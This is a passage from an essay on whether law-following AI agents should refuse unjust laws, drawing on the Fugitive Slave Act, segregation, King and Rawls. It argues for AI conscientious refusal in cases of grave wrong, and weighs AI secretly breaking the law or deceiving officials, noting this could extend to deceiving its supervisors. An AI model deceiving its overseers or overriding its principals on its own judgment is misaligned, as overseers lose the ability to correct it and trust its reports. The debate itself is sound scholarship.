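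An agent that checked only whether a law was validly enacted would have obeyed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. A developer could have the agent also check whether the people affected by a law were able to vote. But most American women could not vote before 1920, so this test would reject most earlier laws, including those against murder. A narrower test would reject only laws that harm people who cannot vote. It would reject the 1850 Act, but it would also raise doubts about many current laws on immigration and children, and somebody would have to decide which of them do harm.

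The Separate Car Act is a better example for Hendrycks than slavery in this respect. Black men in Louisiana could still vote when the state passed the act in 1890, although violence and fraud had made their votes count for less. The state later removed most of them from the rolls, mainly through its constitution of 1898. The number of Black voters on the rolls fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Louisiana kept segregation on trains for decades while few Black residents could vote.

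### Law ahead of opinion

Hendrycks worries that law changes more slowly than people's moral views, but law has sometimes changed faster. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage. A year later, only 20% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Approval caught up with disapproval in 1983, according to Gallup's earlier report *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*. It did not reach a majority until 1997, thirty years after the judgment.

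The comparison is imperfect, because someone can disapprove of a marriage without wanting the state to ban it. Even so, an AI that took its ethics from American public opinion in 1968 would have been a worse guide on this subject than the law. Hendrycks sees it as a weakness of law that many judges want to insulate it from the electorate's moral views, but in *Loving* that insulation protected couples from a disapproving majority.

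His suggestion that AI respect the views of the people it affects might have done better than a national poll, depending on who counts as affected. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white adults. The couple's views alone would have favoured the marriage, but including those of their neighbours and relatives might have changed the result.

### Oppression that broke the law

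Much of the violence and exclusion that Black Americans suffered after slavery was illegal at the time. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, recorded 3,446 lynchings of Black people between 1882 and 1968. These killings were murder under state law, but sheriffs often let mobs take prisoners, and juries rarely convicted anyone. A law-following AI in a sheriff's office would have refused to hand a prisoner over and, if the law required it, would have recorded who came for him.

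The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern registrars broke it whenever they gave Black applicants harder tests than white ones. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but many officials defied the ruling. In 1957, Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. O'Keefe and colleagues especially want government AI to follow the Constitution, so the AI agents they propose should refuse an order like his.

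Even the Separate Car Act required equal accommodation, but railways often gave Black passengers worse cars. An AI that enforced the whole statute would have made the companies improve those cars, but it would still have ordered Homer Plessy out of the whites-only car he had chosen.

Following the law would have done less to prevent discrimination through rules that didn't mention race. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 imposed a poll tax and a literacy test on voters of every race, and the Supreme Court upheld these rules in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898). An AI registrar could have stopped officials from giving Black applicants harder passages to read. It would still have rejected far more Black applicants than white ones, because fewer of them could afford the tax, and slavery and poor schools had left fewer able to read.

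## Who decides that a law is unjust, and what an AI may then do

An AI registrar in Mississippi in 1898 might have refused to give anyone the literacy test if ethics as well as law guided it, but that would have depended largely on where its ethics came from. The white politicians who put the test into the state's constitution thought it proper, and an AI that had learned its morals from them would probably have applied it without objection.

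### Popular morality made the same mistakes

In *Machine Ethics*, a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks warns against relying on popular morality, which is an obvious supplement to the law. He calls the mixture of rules of thumb that most people live by "ordinary morality" and approximates it with ten rules, including not depriving people of freedom and obeying the law. These two rules conflicted in Boston in 1851, and the list does not rank them.

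Hendrycks notes that even a few decades ago ordinary morality made "egregious errors" about race, gender and sexual orientation. He also rejects cultural relativism, the view that people ought to do whatever their culture says, because it implies that slavery is right wherever people practise it. The historical argument therefore counts against relying on popular ethics as well as law. A developer who responded by training an AI on majority opinion would risk repeating similar moral errors.

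He would rather have AI learn the considerations that underlie moral theories, such as wellbeing, autonomy, impartiality and promises. He thinks such a system would be easier to interpret and would probably cope better with unfamiliar situations. History only partly supports this prediction. Abolitionists appealed to impartiality, but a slaveholder who denied that Black people counted equally could appeal to it too.

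AI systems also have to learn about these considerations from people. In one experiment, Hendrycks and his colleagues had people write thousands of short scenarios and kept those that allowed clear-cut comparisons. Eating an apple that turns out to be sour, for example, is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent pod. They trained a model to give each scenario a score, U, so that the better one scored higher. For a pair in which people preferred a to b, training reduced the quantity

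−log σ(U(a) − U(b)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the score of a rises above the score of b.

The model learned some odd values. It scored saving a million lives at 9.338 and saving 100,000 lives at 9.337. It rated surgery with a 50% chance of failure far below surgery with a 50% chance of success, and it ranked winning a spelling bee above finding a cure for malaria. Current models are much more capable and would probably avoid these mistakes, but greater capability does not fix the choice of training data. Researchers who kept only clear-cut comparisons in 1851 would have dropped many questions about slavery if their annotators disagreed about it. If the annotators were all slaveholders, they might have agreed on the wrong answers.

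Language models may also pick up people's habit of treating common conduct as reasonable. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel examined how models judge negligence. Human jurors care more about whether other people usually take a precaution than about what it costs or how well it works, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. The models' judgments showed the same bias. Negligence is a narrow subject, but this habit would be dangerous in a society where a serious wrong is normal.

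### A few developers and many copies

If popular morality isn't good enough, someone has to choose a better standard, and for now that would usually be an AI developer. In another of Hendrycks's experiments, his team marked the morally significant events in 25 text-based games to measure how often AI players misbehaved. They then used a model of human values to adjust the value the player assigned to each action. Hendrycks compares this to a basic artificial conscience, and whoever trains the model of human values decides what that conscience forbids.

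In *The right to break the law?*, the legal scholar Bart Custers (2023) uses "technoregulation" to mean design that both sets a rule and enforces it, such as a speed bump or software that stops drones from flying near airports. He objects that companies often set such rules without democratic debate, and that people may not know who set a rule or how to challenge it. His examples include online platforms that decide what counts as hate speech. An AI that turned down lawful requests because of its developer's values would be open to the same objection.

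O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in a footnote that following the law could reduce this problem. Developers and users could then give AI agents more varied values, because the law would already prevent most of the harm that value-alignment aims to prevent. This is a good answer for requests that the law merely permits, but it doesn't help when the law requires a wrong, because every agent would then have the same duty to take part.

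Variety also matters because a developer's mistake affects every copy of a model. Suppose 1,000 government offices have to apply a just new law, and each has a human clerk with a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it unjust and refusing. If the clerks decide independently, about 50 will refuse. Citizens can go to another office, and the disagreement will alert people to a possible mistake. If every office instead uses the same AI model, also with a 5% chance of error, there is a 95% chance that none will refuse and a 5% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is still 50 refusals, but a single error could now stop the law from operating.

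A model that wrongly complies with an unjust law will also do so in all 1,000 offices. Scale is therefore a reason to worry about the quality of a model's judgements, but does not by itself favour obedience over refusal. A better guide is whether people could correct the mistake. If an AI wrongly refuses to issue a parking fine, an official can issue it later. Once a ship had taken Thomas Sims back to Georgia, nobody in Boston could undo his return. This favours letting an AI refuse in cases of grave and obvious wrong, while leaving disputed questions to voters and courts.

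### Recognising an unjust law

In April 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. was jailed in Birmingham, Alabama, after a protest march. In *Letter From A Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) explained to eight clergymen who had criticised the protests why he urged people to obey some laws and break others. He considered a law unjust if it "degrades human personality". He also gave tests that seem to need less moral judgement. A law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but does not obey it, or if it burdens a minority that had no part in making it because it could not vote. A law can also be just on paper but applied unjustly, as when Birmingham used its permit rule against peaceful marchers.

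An AI that processed parade permits might notice that a law was being applied unjustly sooner than a clerk would, because it could compare thousands of decisions. The test of whether the majority follows its own rule is less reliable. Louisiana's Separate Car Act also barred white passengers from the coaches for Black passengers, so an AI that read the statute literally could conclude that the law treated everyone alike. To see the injustice, the AI would have to understand what segregation meant to the people it affected, which takes the kind of moral judgement that the test seemed to make unnecessary.

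King's opponents also broke laws they thought wrong. He urged people to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools and to disobey segregation ordinances, while many white officials did the reverse. King therefore did not think that believing a law wrong was enough to justify breaking it. He also wanted people to disobey "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty".

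### Refusing openly

The philosopher John Rawls makes similar demands in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and still respect the legal system. Rawls generally reserves civil disobedience for clear and substantial injustice, after normal political appeals have failed. Tax laws rarely qualify, because it is hard to establish whether they are unjust. He intends the theory only for a nearly just democracy, and the United States of 1851 was not one.

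Rawls distinguishes civil disobedience from conscientious refusal, in which someone declines to obey a direct order and the authorities know it. The person does not have to persuade the majority or try every legal remedy first. If a law required someone to help enslave another person, Rawls thinks they could refuse because complying was "simply out of the question". Rawls also cites the writer Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax, partly in protest against slavery.

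Conscientious refusal suits an AI better than civil disobedience. The merchant's agent in Boston could tell the marshal that it would not help and leave him to search for the runaway himself. It would not have to campaign against the Fugitive Slave Act. Such a campaign would raise much greater worries about its developer's political power. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors that military AI could stay out of an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That suggestion concerns unclear law, but an AI could also stand aside when a law is clear but wicked.

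An AI could refuse more openly than most people can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* explains that publicity can mean acting in the open, giving one's name, warning the authorities in advance or taking responsibility afterwards. An AI agent could tell its user why it was refusing and keep a record for auditors. Its developer could publish a list of the laws the agent would not help to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow, and such a rule could easily cover refusals. Critics of Rawls object that advance warning lets the authorities stop a protest before it starts. This objection matters less for a refusal, since the authorities cannot prevent a refusal just by knowing about it.

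An AI can refuse without violence and still put heavy pressure on people. Some philosophers think civil disobedience should only persuade, while others allow non-violent coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, King concluded after the Montgomery bus boycott that appeals to conscience also needed disruption. A boycott requires thousands of people to agree and to bear some of the hardship, but if a government relied on one company's AI, that company could halt a public service with a single decision.

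Accepting the penalty is the condition an AI is least able to meet. Rawls observes that it is hard to convince other people that one is acting from conscience, or even to be sure of it oneself, and that accepting a penalty helps. King went to jail for breaking the law, but an AI has no liberty to lose. A developer could pay a fine on its behalf, but a rich company might regard the fine as an ordinary business cost. In many cases the penalty would fall on someone else. If an AI conductor in Louisiana had refused to separate passengers by race, the railway might have been penalized for a choice the AI's developer had made.

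O'Keefe and colleagues report that workshop participants repeatedly worried that courts could not fairly decide whether an AI had breached a duty unless the AI had some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. Without such rights, a court might never hear the argument that a law was invalid or that the AI had a good reason to break it.

### Breaking the law in secret

The runaway who wants a route to Canada needs more than a refusal to help the marshal. Rawls calls secret violations of a fugitive slave law "conscientious evasion". The help has to be secret, because an agent that announced where it had sent him would help the marshal find him. King himself wrote that he would have helped Jews in Hitler's Germany, where this was illegal, and helping them openly would also have exposed them.

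Some philosophers don't require civil disobedience to be done openly. They count Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance because, although he acted secretly, he later took responsibility. An AI could likewise help the runaway secretly and admit it once he was safe. The philosopher John Morreall goes much further and argues that even assaulting a slaveholder who was chasing a runaway could be justifiable civil disobedience.

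These are good arguments about what a person should have done in 1851, but they do not transfer easily to AI. An agent willing to deceive a marshal for a good reason might also deceive its supervisors for a reason it wrongly thought was good. People can examine an open refusal and correct the judgement behind it, but they may not discover a secret violation until much later, if at all. Nobody can yet guarantee what values an AI system has, so it is easier to defend a rule that lets the system refuse openly but not break the law secretly.

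That rule would have left the runaway in Boston to find his route without the agent's help. The agent could still have kept quiet about him, because the Act did not require people to volunteer information, and it could have openly refused to answer if the marshal asked. But this would have helped him much less than hiding him and taking him north, as some people did for fugitives.

### Why legal systems may need some disobedience

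Perfect obedience could also make bad laws last longer. Custers argues that people who break a rule sometimes reveal that it is unfair. Police officers and judges see the resulting cases and can be lenient, and lawmakers may eventually change the rule. Many Western countries, for example, stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. If technology makes a rule impossible to break, or automatically punishes every violation, officials can miss these signs. Custers compares this to evolution, in which a species with little genetic variation may fail to adapt.

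He gives apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States as examples of why formal procedures are not enough. In both countries the procedures for changing the laws were also unfair, so the victims often needed some disobedience to get their complaints onto the political agenda. This strengthens the objection to relying on reform, because an AI that obeyed every law could remove some of the pressure that leads to reform.

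The comparison with evolution has limits, which Custers partly acknowledges. A rule can survive because it suits powerful people, as segregation did for decades. He also rejects a right for citizens to break the law, since rules would be pointless if people could choose which ones to follow. He would rather give officers and judges discretion not to enforce a rule, and require officers to explain when they depart from it. But discretion also helped maintain white supremacy. Southern sheriffs used it to let lynch mobs go unpunished, and registrars used it to turn away Black voters. Requiring explanations helps only if someone with power reads them and objects.

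O'Keefe and colleagues cite Custers in the seventh question of their research agenda, which asks how rigorously a law-following AI should obey the law. Their reasons for not demanding perfect obedience are that some disobedience is needed and that, in practice, it is often hard to predict how a law will apply.

The practical reason would not have helped the runaway once the Massachusetts court had upheld the Fugitive Slave Act. Disobedience meant to help the law develop might cover his case, but O'Keefe and colleagues do not say which agents should disobey, how often, or whether it should matter that a law is unjust.

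The 2025 workshop in Cambridge discussed the same problem, mainly for everyday laws. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues compare law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law. Zurich, for example, removed a speed camera after it issued millions in fines. Automatic compliance could also give rarely enforced rules much more force than legislators intended. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that there are many laws AI agents should probably not obey perfectly. But the proceedings do not discuss what an agent should do about a gravely unjust law.

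They warn that an AI could discriminate in deciding whom to refuse. If it learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request but grant the same one from a woman. An AI that refused on ethical grounds could make the same mistake, so its developer would need to check whom it refused as well as why.

Whether AI agents can refuse to apply an unjust law could also depend on how governments enforce a requirement to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in sensitive government roles should have to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment. If the test treated an open refusal to apply an unjust law the same as a henchman's crime, developers would have a reason to train such refusals out of their systems.

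They also raise the possibility of computer chips that would run only agents certified as law-following by a private or government body. This could stop criminals from using AI henchmen. But if a government certifier had existed in 1851, President Millard Fillmore, who was determined to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act, could have used it to shut down any agent that refused to help a marshal.
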